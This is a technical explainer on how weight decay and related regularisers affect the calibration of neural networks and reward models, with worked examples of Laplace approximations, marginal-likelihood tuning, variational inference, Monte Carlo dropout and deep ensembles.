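Developers usually train language models with Adam or a relative of it. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If $C$ is the diagonal matrix of these sizes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, give the two updates as

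$$\text{L2 penalty:}\quad w \leftarrow (I-\eta c\,C^{-1})\,w - \eta\, C^{-1}\nabla L$$

$$\text{decoupled weight decay:}\quad w \leftarrow (1-\eta c)\,w - \eta\, C^{-1}\nabla L$$

AdamW, the variant of Adam with decoupled decay, uses the second update. Suppose two weights have typical gradient sizes of 10 and 0.1. The L2 update shrinks the weight with the small gradients 100 times as fast as the other, while decoupled decay shrinks both by the same fraction. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoupled decay approximately corresponds to a penalty of $w^\top C w$, which is heavier on weights with large gradients and changes with $C$ during training. The formula $\lambda = nc$ therefore does not give the prior precision under AdamW. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, decoupled decay gave better test accuracy than the L2 penalty wherever the two differ.

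The strength of decoupled decay also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. One epoch over 60,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 938 steps. With a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, decay alone shrinks a weight by less than 0.1% in total. The run ends long before the weights reach a balance between loss and penalty, so a decay setting that matters in a long pretraining run may have almost no effect in a short fine-tuning run.

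Weight decay works differently in networks with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread over each batch. Halving all the weights of such a layer therefore doesn't change the network's output, so a penalty on their size cannot make the network simpler or less confident. Decay nevertheless raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They attribute this to a higher effective learning rate. Only the direction of a normalised layer's weight vector affects the output, and a gradient step turns a short vector further than a long one. The effective learning rate is roughly $\eta/\|w\|^2$, so smaller weights mean faster learning and noisier steps, and this noise acts as a regulariser.

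They tested the explanation by training a network without decay and rescaling each layer's weights after every epoch to the length they had in a network with decay. This closed almost all of the accuracy gap. Without decay or rescaling, the effective learning rate fell tenfold within 50 epochs.

The other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature. With K-FAC, weight decay approximately penalises how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the input. It also keeps the weights small enough that a stabilising term in the optimiser does not dominate the curvature estimate.

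All of this evidence is about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that decay on the last layer, the only one without batch normalisation, made little difference to accuracy. It could still affect calibration, because the size of the last layer's weights sets the scale of the logits, which changes the model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Decay could affect the calibration of a typical reward model in the same way, because the reward comes from a linear layer after the final normalisation.

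### What decay does to calibration

The classic evidence comes from a 2017 study of image classifiers by Guo and colleagues. Researchers were by then using less weight decay, and the best 2015 models on the ImageNet benchmark used a tenth as much as their predecessors. Guo and colleagues varied the decay of a 110-layer network whose only other regularisation was data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and batch normalisation. Accuracy was best at an intermediate setting. ECE kept improving well beyond that setting, then rose slightly at the end, which they suspect happened because such strong decay hindered training. They do not claim to have shown that a lack of regularisation causes miscalibration. The experiment also does not show whether decay does more than a temperature would, because anything that shrinks overconfident logits lowers ECE.

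In *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Joo and Chung (2020) trained residual networks with decoupled weight decay, starting from the usual rate of 0.0001. Stronger decay improved both NLL and ECE up to a rate of 0.001. At 0.003 and above, all the weights collapsed to zero because the decay was stronger than the gradient updates. At 0.003, this took about 50 epochs. These thresholds depend on their networks and learning-rate schedule and won't carry over to other set-ups.

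They also worked out how large the logits should have been, by fitting a temperature to the network with standard decay and measuring its rescaled logits. Every decay rate they tried up to 0.001 left the logits far larger than this target, and every rate from 0.003 up shrank them to zero. ECE is a poor guide here because, on a test set with 100 equally common classes, a collapsed network has a confidence and an accuracy of 1%, which gives an ECE of about 0.

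*Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration* (Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszár, 2024) reports that better-calibrated networks typically sit at sharper minima than their baselines, meaning that small changes to their weights raise the loss more. This is at odds with the popular explanation that regularisation works by leading training to flat minima. If the result holds, a developer cannot rely on flatness to choose a penalty.

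In a follow-up, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained an 18-layer residual network under several conditions, using the same ten random starts and the same order of data for each. On CIFAR-10, a weight decay of 0.0005 lowered ECE only from 0.186 to 0.174 and left accuracy at 72%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered ECE from 0.220 to 0.099, while accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.1%. The minima became sharper in both cases, and on CIFAR-100 one sharpness measure rose from 32 to 137. Because calibration improved as the minima became sharper, it should be measured directly rather than inferred from flatness.

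The same experiment shows why developers should not choose the penalty by ECE alone. It also included a network trained with data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. On CIFAR-100 this network reached 70.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.145. Selecting on ECE alone would favour the network with weight decay, which has a lower ECE but classifies only 52% of the images correctly.

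### Penalising the outputs instead

A developer who wants smaller logits can penalise them directly. For a classifier with logits $f_j(x_i)$ on a batch of $m$ examples, a squared penalty adds

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j} f_j(x_i)^2$$

to the loss, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Unlike a penalty on the weights, it has the same meaning whether or not the layers use normalisation. Joo and Chung tested this penalty along with three others. One uses absolute values in place of squares. Another charges the distance between the distribution of the logits in a batch and a standard Gaussian (the sliced Wasserstein distance), and the last, projected error function regularisation, is a simplified version of that distance. They averaged the results over five runs. For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 they report:

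| Training | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 1.31 | 0.140 |
| Standard, then a fitted temperature | 74.6% | 1.15 | 0.084 |
| Absolute logits penalised | 76.3% | 1.27 | 0.078 |
| Squared logits penalised | 75.8% | 1.07 | 0.055 |
| Distance to a Gaussian penalised | 76.3% | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| Projected error function penalised | 76.2% | 1.15 | 0.047 |

The squared penalty does better than the fitted temperature on both NLL and ECE, and it also improves accuracy, which a temperature cannot do. The absolute penalty has a lower ECE than the fitted temperature but a considerably worse NLL, which a ranking by ECE alone would hide. The table includes a fitted temperature only for the standard network. Some of the penalised networks could also gain from one, so the table may understate what they can achieve.

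In these networks the logits shrank by more than two thirds, yet the total size of the weights often grew. This confirms that the size of the weights is a poor guide to the size of the outputs when most layers are normalised.

Joo and Chung found similar effects in text classification with BERT, an early pretrained language model. On newsgroup posts, the squared penalty lowered ECE from 0.064 to 0.032 and NLL from 0.70 to 0.64, with slightly better accuracy. On scientific abstracts, ECE fell from 0.083 to 0.058 but NLL stayed at 0.94.

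They also report that penalised networks are much better at detecting their own mistakes than an ensemble of five networks, scoring 5.1 to 10.2 against the ensemble's 0.6. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the measure covers only confidence thresholds up to 0.5. A network whose confidence rarely falls below 0.5 scores close to zero, however well its confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. AUROC would have been a fairer test of refinement.

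### Recent evidence from language models

Recent studies of language models examine weight decay and calibration separately. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that larger decay during pretraining lets a model gain more from fine-tuning. A base model that performs worse after pretraining can even perform better after fine-tuning. They also found that decay makes a model's internal representations easier to separate with a linear boundary. This might help a reward model, whose last layer is linear, but they measured performance on downstream tasks, not calibration.

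Work on calibration in fine-tuned language models has turned to other regularisers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that calibration deteriorates markedly after instruction tuning. Label smoothing can prevent this, but its effect is much weaker in some settings, a difference they link to a model's hidden size and vocabulary size. Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that training on human preferences makes language models overconfident. For models they fine-tune further for performance, they add an ECE penalty to the loss.

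These results concern language models' confidence in their own answers. They support the general point that fine-tuning can damage calibration, but they don't show how much weight decay would help, so a developer training a reward model has to measure that.

### Do regularisers only lower confidence?

Singh and colleagues object to the whole approach. When a network is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so a regulariser can lower ECE by reducing confidence on every prediction. Label smoothing works this way because its extra term is smallest when all classes get the same probability. Reducing confidence on right and wrong predictions alike brings their confidence levels closer together, so the network loses refinement.

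In their measurements on CIFAR-10, label smoothing improved the ECE of a 16-layer network from 0.048 to 0.039 but worsened its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.76. AUROC also fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set of the same kind. On ImageNet, label smoothing made both measures worse.

Other regularisers did much less harm. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, lowered the ECE of a 121-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.085 to 0.031, while AUROC fell only from 0.871 to 0.866. A penalty on overly peaked probabilities improved both measures for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The strong evidence against label smoothing therefore doesn't extend to every regulariser, and Singh and colleagues did not test weight decay.

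They also argue algebraically that better refinement lowers ECE. This step does not hold in general, because it replaces the network's accuracy with a formula for the accuracy of a rule that uses confidence to sort right predictions from wrong ones. The network's own accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right, which does not depend on how confidence ranks them.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best reply to the objection by splitting the NLL into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is how much the best possible relabelling of the network's probabilities would lower the NLL, and refinement error is the NLL that remains. For the 1,000 example pairs used earlier to illustrate ECE, the NLL was 0.656 as trained and 0.599 with the true accuracies, so the calibration error is 0.057 and the refinement error is 0.599.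 Refinement error is broader than AUROC because it falls both when a model gets more pairs right and when its confidence better separates right from wrong.

A simple model shows how a weight penalty affects the two parts. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The true probability of a class is then $\sigma(w^{*\top}x)$ for some ideal weight vector $w^*$. For a fitted vector $w$, Berta and colleagues define

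$$a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w^*}{\|w\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\, w}.$$

The quantity $a_w$ depends only on the direction of $w$ and determines the refinement error. The length $\|w\|_\Sigma$ determines how confident the model is, and the model is perfectly calibrated when the length equals $a_w$. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this model it removes all the calibration error and doesn't change the refinement error. An L2 penalty changes both the length and the direction, as the two features in the ten-pair example showed. The penalty can improve refinement by shrinking poorly supported weights, or harm it by shrinking useful ones.

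Berta and colleagues show that calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalty strengths. How evenly the useful information is spread over the features determines which error is lowest at the stronger penalty. The penalty that minimises NLL is a compromise that minimises neither error. In one example with 2,000 training cases and 1,000 features, choosing the penalty by refinement error and rescaling afterwards lowered the final NLL by 2%. The reduction reached 25% in other settings of the same model.

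Singh and colleagues are therefore right that a low ECE can hide a loss of refinement. The remedy is to choose the weight penalty that gives the best refinement and correct calibration afterwards, which does not reduce refinement.

### Choosing the strength

A common recipe is to train with several penalty strengths, select the one with the lowest NLL on held-out data, and then fit a temperature. The work of Berta and colleagues suggests fitting a temperature to every candidate before comparing them.

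In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, selecting on plain NLL would pick the model that gave every pair the same confidence, because its NLL is 0.617 and the original model's is 0.656. Once each model has its own temperature, the original model has the lower NLL, at 0.601 against 0.617.

The sweep should start at zero, then try penalties that increase by a factor of about 3 until accuracy on the training pairs clearly drops. For an L2 penalty, recording the prior precision $nc$ next to $c$ makes it easier to carry the result over to a dataset of another size. For AdamW, the product of learning rate, decay and number of steps gives the fraction by which decay alone would shrink a weight, as long as that fraction is small. If it stays below 1% across the whole sweep, the sweep has hardly tested decay. Everything else, including the random starts, should stay the same between runs. Networks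 meant for an ensemble may need a different strength from a network used alone.

For each trained model, the developer computes the reward margins on the held-out pairs, fits a temperature, and records the NLL with that temperature applied. The developer also records accuracy and AUROC, since a drop in either is a warning. In Berta and colleagues' image experiments, choosing when to stop training by this rescaled NLL gave a lower final NLL than choosing by plain NLL and fitting a temperature at the end. Their results on tabular data were similar for datasets with at least 10,000 examples but noisy for small ones. They warn that the rescaled NLL is more prone to overfitting when the held-out set is small, and suggest cross-validation in that case.

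Differences between candidates are often small, so the developer should compute them pair by pair. If two models' NLLs typically differ by 0.1 on a pair, in either direction, the average difference over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.003, so a gap of 0.002 is too small to favour either model. Retraining with the best settings from a few random starts shows how much of the gap is due to chance.

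Finally, the developer compares the penalised model's NLL on the test pairs with that of the unpenalised model at its own fitted temperature. Unless the penalised model's NLL is lower by more than the noise, the developer can leave out the penalty and keep the temperature.

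## Averaging over weights instead of choosing one setting

A weight penalty and a fitted temperature both leave the developer with one setting of the weights, and every prediction comes from that setting. In the ten-pair example, many other weights explain the raters' choices almost as well. A Bayesian method computes a prediction from each of these settings and averages them, counting each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. Write $m_w = r_w(x,y_1) - r_w(x,y_2)$ for the reward margin under weights $w$. The averaged probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is then

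$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, D) = \int \sigma(m_w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

This is the predictive integral. Using only the MAP estimate amounts to replacing the whole integral with the value of $\sigma(m_w)$ at one point.

Averaging also makes it possible to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and for two outcomes it ranges from 0 at certainty to 0.69 at 50%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt measure the disagreement within an ensemble as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every plausible setting gives 60% for the funny toast, both entropies are 0.673 and the difference is 0, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If three settings give 99%, 95% and 10%, the averaged prediction of 68% has an entropy of 0.627, while the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.193. The difference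 of 0.434 is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. A 68% output from a single network doesn't show which case applies.

The integral has one dimension for each weight in the network, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Bayesian methods differ mainly in how they approximate the posterior.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that a developer has already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, derive it as follows. Call the penalised loss

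$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(w)}$. Near the MAP estimate $\hat{w}$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(w) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat{w}) + (w-\hat{w})^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top \nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\hat{w})\,(w-\hat{w}).$$

The middle term vanishes because the slope is zero at a minimum. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has two parts. The penalty contributes $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the data contribute $H$, the Hessian of minus the log-likelihood. Taking the exponential of minus this quadratic gives a Gaussian:

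$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Both Daxberger et al. and Yang et al. print a line with the sign of $\lambda I$ reversed. Implementers can check the sign in a direction without data, where $H$ is zero. The correct formula gives a variance of $1/\lambda$ there, and the reversed one gives the impossible value $-1/\lambda$.

The derivation of the Laplace approximation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. A reward model trained for a single epoch usually stops before that, where the gradient is not zero, so the approximation describes the curvature around a point that is not quite the MAP estimate.

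For a reward that is linear in its weights, $H$ has a simple form:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. A pair contributes most when the model predicts 50%, where $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25, and almost nothing at 99.5%, where it is 0.005. For a deep network, replacing $d_i$ with the gradient of the margin gives the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, the usual approximation to the Hessian.

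The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a network with 7 billion weights. The last layer of a reward model with 4,096 features needs only 17 million, so many developers apply the approximation to that layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. Another option, Kronecker factorisation (KFAC), treats layers as independent and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this cuts storage from about $3 \times 10^{14}$ numbers to 34 million. Daxberger and colleagues recommend the last layer with KFAC as the default. *RewardUQ* notes that work on reward models usually confines the approximation to the linear head or a LoRA adapter.

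### From uncertain weights to an averaged prediction

The Gaussian describes the weights, but the developer needs a probability for a pair of answers. The usual route treats the margin as a linear function of the weights near $\hat{w}$:

$$m_w \approx m_{\hat{w}} + g^\top (w - \hat{w}),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin at $\hat{w}$. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so the margin has mean $m_{\hat{w}}$ and variance

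$$s^2 = g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

Since $g$ is defined for the margin rather than for a single reward, the arbitrary constant in the rewards cancels. When only the last layer is uncertain, the margin is linear in the uncertain weights, so this step is exact.

Sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the full network on each sample can give poor predictions, even though it looks more faithful. Daxberger and colleagues repeat an explanation from earlier work that combining the Gauss–Newton matrix with the original network is inconsistent, because the matrix describes the linearised network.

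The last step is to average the sigmoid over the Gaussian margin. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation from 1990. It replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, which has nearly the same shape and a known average. The result is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_{\hat{w}}}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

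The square root acts like a temperature that the method computes separately for each pair. It is at least 1 and grows with the variance. Dividing the margin by it does not change the sign, so accuracy stays the same. Unlike a single fitted temperature, it can change how predictions rank by confidence, so it can improve or damage refinement.

### The ten pairs again

In the example with one weight and ten unanimous pairs, $H$ is $10p(1-p)$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the MAP weight is 5.25 and $p$ is 0.995, so the ten pairs contribute a curvature of only 0.052. The variance is $1/(0.052 + 0.01)$, or about 16, which makes the divisor 2.7 and lowers confidence from 0.995 to 0.87. At $\lambda = 1$ the curvature is 1.37, the variance is 0.42 and the divisor is 1.08, so confidence falls only from 0.84 to 0.82.

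With a single weight, a computer can also evaluate the predictive integral directly, which shows how good the approximation is.

| Prior precision λ | Variance of the weight (Laplace) | Confidence at the MAP estimate | Laplace average | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

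Most of the fall in the first row happens because the Gaussian fits the posterior badly. Ten wins out of ten almost rule out a negative weight but hardly distinguish a weight of 5 from one of 15, so the exact posterior falls steeply on the left and slowly on the right. A symmetric Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 puts nearly 10% of its probability on negative weights, compared with about 0.002% under the exact posterior. At $\lambda = 1$ the prior keeps the weight in a range where the Gaussian fits well.

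The exact average of 0.99 also shows that averaging cannot correct a poor prior. With a standard deviation of 10, the prior puts about three quarters of its probability on weights above 3 or below −3, which correspond to win rates above 95% or below 5%. After ten wins, that prior correctly leads to near-certainty. A developer who finds 0.99 too confident after ten pairs disagrees with the prior, and computing the integral more accurately will not resolve that disagreement.

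Averaging matters more when a new pair goes beyond the training data. In the earlier case where one answer has three more worked examples than the other, the MAP confidence at $\lambda = 1$ was 0.993. The variance of the margin grows with the square of the difference in worked examples, from 0.42 to 3.8, so averaging lowers the confidence to 0.96 (0.97 with the exact integral). Adding more worked examples raises the margin and its standard deviation in the same proportion, so the averaged confidence under the Gaussian can never pass 0.98, whereas the MAP confidence would approach 1.

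### One constant with two jobs

Suppose the example has a second feature, the number of times an answer repeats a phrase, and this number is the same for both answers in every training pair. The ten pairs then contain no information about the feature's weight. The MAP estimate of the weight is 0, because only the penalty acts on it, and the posterior variance is exactly $1/\lambda$, the same as before training.

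This gives $\lambda$ two effects. A larger value shrinks the weights that the data support, which lowers confidence on familiar pairs. It also shrinks the model's uncertainty about weights that the data don't constrain, such as a weight on repeated phrases. For an answer that repeats a phrase five times, that weight alone gives the reward a standard deviation of 50 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5 at $\lambda = 1$, although the data provide equally little evidence about it in both cases.

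The two effects can change confidence in opposite directions. When an answer that has a worked example and repeats a phrase five times is compared with an answer that has neither, the MAP estimates are unaffected by the repetition and give 0.995 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.84 at $\lambda = 1$. The Laplace averages are 0.54 and 0.62, respectively. The strongly penalised model is therefore more confident than the weakly penalised one on this unfamiliar pair, although it is less confident on a familiar pair, at 0.82 against 0.87. A developer who raises the penalty to reduce overconfidence on a test set can thus make the Laplace average more confident on unfamiliar answers.

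In a network with many weights, the same thing happens along each eigenvector of $H$. The posterior variance along an eigenvector is $1/(h+\lambda)$, where $h$ is the curvature from the data. The data determine most of this variance when $h$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and the prior does when $h$ is close to zero. The prior precision of 600 from the earlier example would limit the standard deviation to 0.04 in every direction that the data don't constrain.

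Developers can train with one value of $\lambda$ and use another in the covariance. Kristiadi and colleagues do this, and Daxberger and colleagues describe it as a standard option. Developers who use AdamW have little choice but to do this, because its decay coefficient does not translate into a prior precision. Strictly, the result is no longer the approximate posterior of a single model, since the centre of the Gaussian comes from one prior and its width from another. Kristiadi and colleagues show that, with the centre fixed, confidence falls as the prior variance in the covariance grows, and returns to its unaveraged value as that variance goes to zero. Too large a variance makes the network underconfident on familiar data, so developers still have to find a compromise.

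### Far from the training data

The ceiling of 0.98 in the worked example is a simple case of the theorem for which Kristiadi and colleagues' paper is best known. The theorem concerns ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function $\max(0,z)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant in each. If any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\delta$, then $\delta x$ eventually stays inside one region, where the logit changes linearly with $\delta$. Hein and two co-authors had proved in 2019 that the network's confidence therefore tends to 1 for almost every starting input. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays this but does not prevent it.

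With a Gaussian over the weights, the standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to $\delta$. The factor cancels in the ratio, and confidence settles at a value below 1. If only the last layer is uncertain, with mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the bound is

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\, v_{\min}}}\right),$$

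where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. A similar bound holds when all layers are uncertain and the network has at least as many weights as inputs. It also involves how strongly the slope of the logit depends on the weights.

The theorem covers two-class networks, and its "confidence" is the value given by the approximate square-root formula, not the exact integral. The Gaussian can be any with positive variance in every direction and need not be a posterior. If the network has no biases (constant terms), confidence approaches its limit from below beyond some finite distance. For networks with biases, the paper only bounds the limit.

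The title overstates this result, because the theorem doesn't show that confidence falls close to 50%. Since $v_{\min}$ cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, the number inside the sigmoid is at least $1.6\,\|\mu\|\sqrt{\lambda}$. A last layer of 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.016 has a length of about 1. With a prior precision of 600, the bound is then at least $\sigma(39)$, which is indistinguishable from 1. The true limit for a given input can be much lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

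For reward models, the last-layer bound only needs the logit to be linear in the last layer's weights, because the margin is at most $\|\mu\|$ times the length of the feature vector, and its standard deviation is at least $\sqrt{v_{\min}}$ times that length. The bound therefore holds for any network with a linear head, including a language model that is not a ReLU network, and for every input, whether near the training data or far from it. But because the same bound applies to every pair, only the variance $s^2$ can separate familiar answers from strange ones. Text also can't be scaled up without limit, and a final normalisation layer keeps a reward model's features bounded anyway. The more realistic danger is an answer of repeated phrases whose features resemble those of good answers. A last-layer method would give such an answer a small variance, and the theorem does not rule this out.

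### Choosing λ by the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, makes it possible to choose $\lambda$ from the training data alone. It is the probability of the observed labels when the weights are a random draw from the prior:

$$p(D \mid \lambda) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w \mid \lambda)\, dw$$

Maximum likelihood favours whichever model can fit the data best. The marginal likelihood also takes account of how many other datasets the prior could have produced, because a prior that spreads its probability over many possible datasets can give only a little to each. For a network with $d$ weights, the Laplace approximation provides an estimate:

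$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{w}\|^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(H + \lambda I)$$

The first term increases with fit, and the second penalises weights that are large relative to the prior. The last two combine into the Occam factor, which in one dimension is the posterior standard deviation divided by the prior standard deviation. It is 0.65 in the ten-pair example at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.40 at $\lambda = 0.01$. The developer computes the estimate for several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the highest estimate, or adjusts $\lambda$ during training by following the estimate's gradient. *laplax* (2025), a software package for JAX, supports both this kind of model selection and predictive uncertainty.

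The method gives a sensible result when the raters disagree. If the answer with the worked example had won eight of ten pairs, the marginal likelihood would peak at $\lambda \approx 0.6$, where the MAP confidence is 0.74.

Choosing $\lambda$ by maximising the marginal likelihood can fail, as the ten unanimous pairs show. The marginal likelihood is 0.002 at $\lambda = 10$, 0.03 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.39 at $\lambda = 0.01$. It keeps rising towards 0.5 as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so maximising it removes the penalty. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each outcome after learning from the earlier pairs. The first probability is 0.5 whatever $\lambda$ is. After one win, the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 0.92 for the second pair, while the model with $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.59. A very small $\lambda$ puts most of the prior probability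 on raters almost always agreeing, which fits ten unanimous pairs. The same problem can arise with reward-model data, because most pairs have only one label and a large enough network can separate them.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the prior makes the training data, whereas a developer wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. The two can conflict. A wide prior predicts the first few examples badly, which lowers the product even if the model learns quickly and predicts all later examples well. A narrower prior can have a higher marginal likelihood but lead to a worse posterior that underfits. The paper proposes scoring only the later predictions, a quantity it calls the conditional marginal likelihood, to correct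 the bias against wide priors. That bias was not the problem in the unanimous example, where dropping the first pair still leaves $\lambda = 0.01$ far ahead, at 0.78 against 0.06.

Lotfi and colleagues credit the method with choosing the parameters of Gaussian processes better than cross-validation, and with comparing fixed hypotheses before any fitting, but they find the Laplace estimate poorly suited to tuning modern deep networks. Daxberger and colleagues are more favourable, calling the method a more principled alternative to cross-validation. Their software uses it by default to tune the prior after training, and they suggest using it during training only where good settings are unknown or no validation data exist. A developer who has held-out preference pairs can directly measure the relevant quantity, the averaged prediction's NLL on those pairs.

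Neither approach provides information about the untested directions. A weight that never affects a training pair contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the marginal likelihood, whatever its prior variance. The value of $\lambda$ is therefore set entirely by the weights that the data test, and the formula then applies it to the rest. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that held-out pairs from the same source have the same limitation. When tuning the prior variance, they therefore add a second term that rewards high entropy on a set of unfamiliar inputs. In their image experiments, random noise was sufficient for this set. For a reward model, the developer has to decide which strange answers should produce high uncertainty, and the chosen variance will depend on that decision.

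### Variational inference

Where the Laplace approximation derives a Gaussian from the curvature at one point, variational inference fits one during training. The developer chooses a family of simple distributions $q(w)$, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight (the mean-field family), and adjusts its means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

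The first term is higher when typical draws from $q$ explain the data well, and the second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. This objective equals the log marginal likelihood minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. It is therefore a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and maximising it brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the family allows.

Variational inference copes better with skewed posteriors because it fits the region around the minimum and not just the curvature there. However, it needs two numbers for every weight and makes training noisier. The developer also has to change the training program and cannot add the method to a finished reward model. Daxberger and colleagues describe the optimisation as slower and often unstable without careful tuning. In their measurements, variational inference and ensembles both took two to five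 times as long to run as a single network.

The mean-field family cannot represent correlations between weights. In the ten-pair example, if every answer with a worked example also has headings, the data can determine only the sum of the two weights. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the posterior variance of their difference is then 20, because the data don't constrain it. The mean-field fit to the Laplace Gaussian gives 6.9, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about a new pair in which one answer has a worked example and the other has headings. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian has the same fault.

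### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a regulariser that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off after training, runs the network several times on each input and averages the outputs. The runs share one learned set of weights and differ in which units are active. Training takes no extra compute if the network already uses dropout, but a prediction averaged over 20 runs takes 20 times as much compute as a single run.

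The spread reflects the dropout rate and the size of the weights, not the amount of data. If the single feature in the ten-pair example drops out 10% of the time and $\lambda$ is 1, the variance of the margin is 0.26. With 1,000 unanimous pairs, the data are far more informative, but the variance rises to 2.6 because the weight is larger. The Laplace variance instead falls from 0.42 to 0.16. If a feature's weight is zero because the data never tested it, dropping the feature changes nothing, so it adds no variance. Kristiadi and colleagues also note that dropout, unlike their formula, can change which class the averaged prediction favours.

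### Deep ensembles

The members of a deep ensemble differ in their random initial weights and in the order of their training examples. Fredsgaard and Schmidt report that the initial weights account for most of the variety among members. An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times as much storage, and $M$ times as much computation for training and prediction. Training each member on a different random sample of the data is a standard technique with simpler models, but it often harms deep ensembles because deep networks perform worse when trained on less data.

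Averaging the members' predictions helps even if nobody looks at how much they disagree. The NLL of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the members. If three members give the chosen answer probabilities of 99%, 95% and 10%, their average NLL is 0.79, but the NLL of the 68% average is 0.39. If raters had preferred the other answer, the figures would be 2.57 and 1.14. The gain grows with disagreement, so the best penalty for one network may be too strong for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the best weight decay was weaker for the ensemble in three of four tasks and the same in the fourth, which used text. On tabular data, it was 0.000018 for an ensemble of eight networks and 0.000056 for a single network.

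An ensemble's main advantage over the Gaussian methods is that it can cover several separate minima of the loss. A deep network has many such minima, and training from different starting weights can lead to different ones, while the Laplace approximation and mean-field inference each describe only the region around one minimum. Daxberger and colleagues argue, however, that one minimum is often enough in practice, because a network's outputs depend on its weights in such a complicated way that even nearby settings can behave differently.

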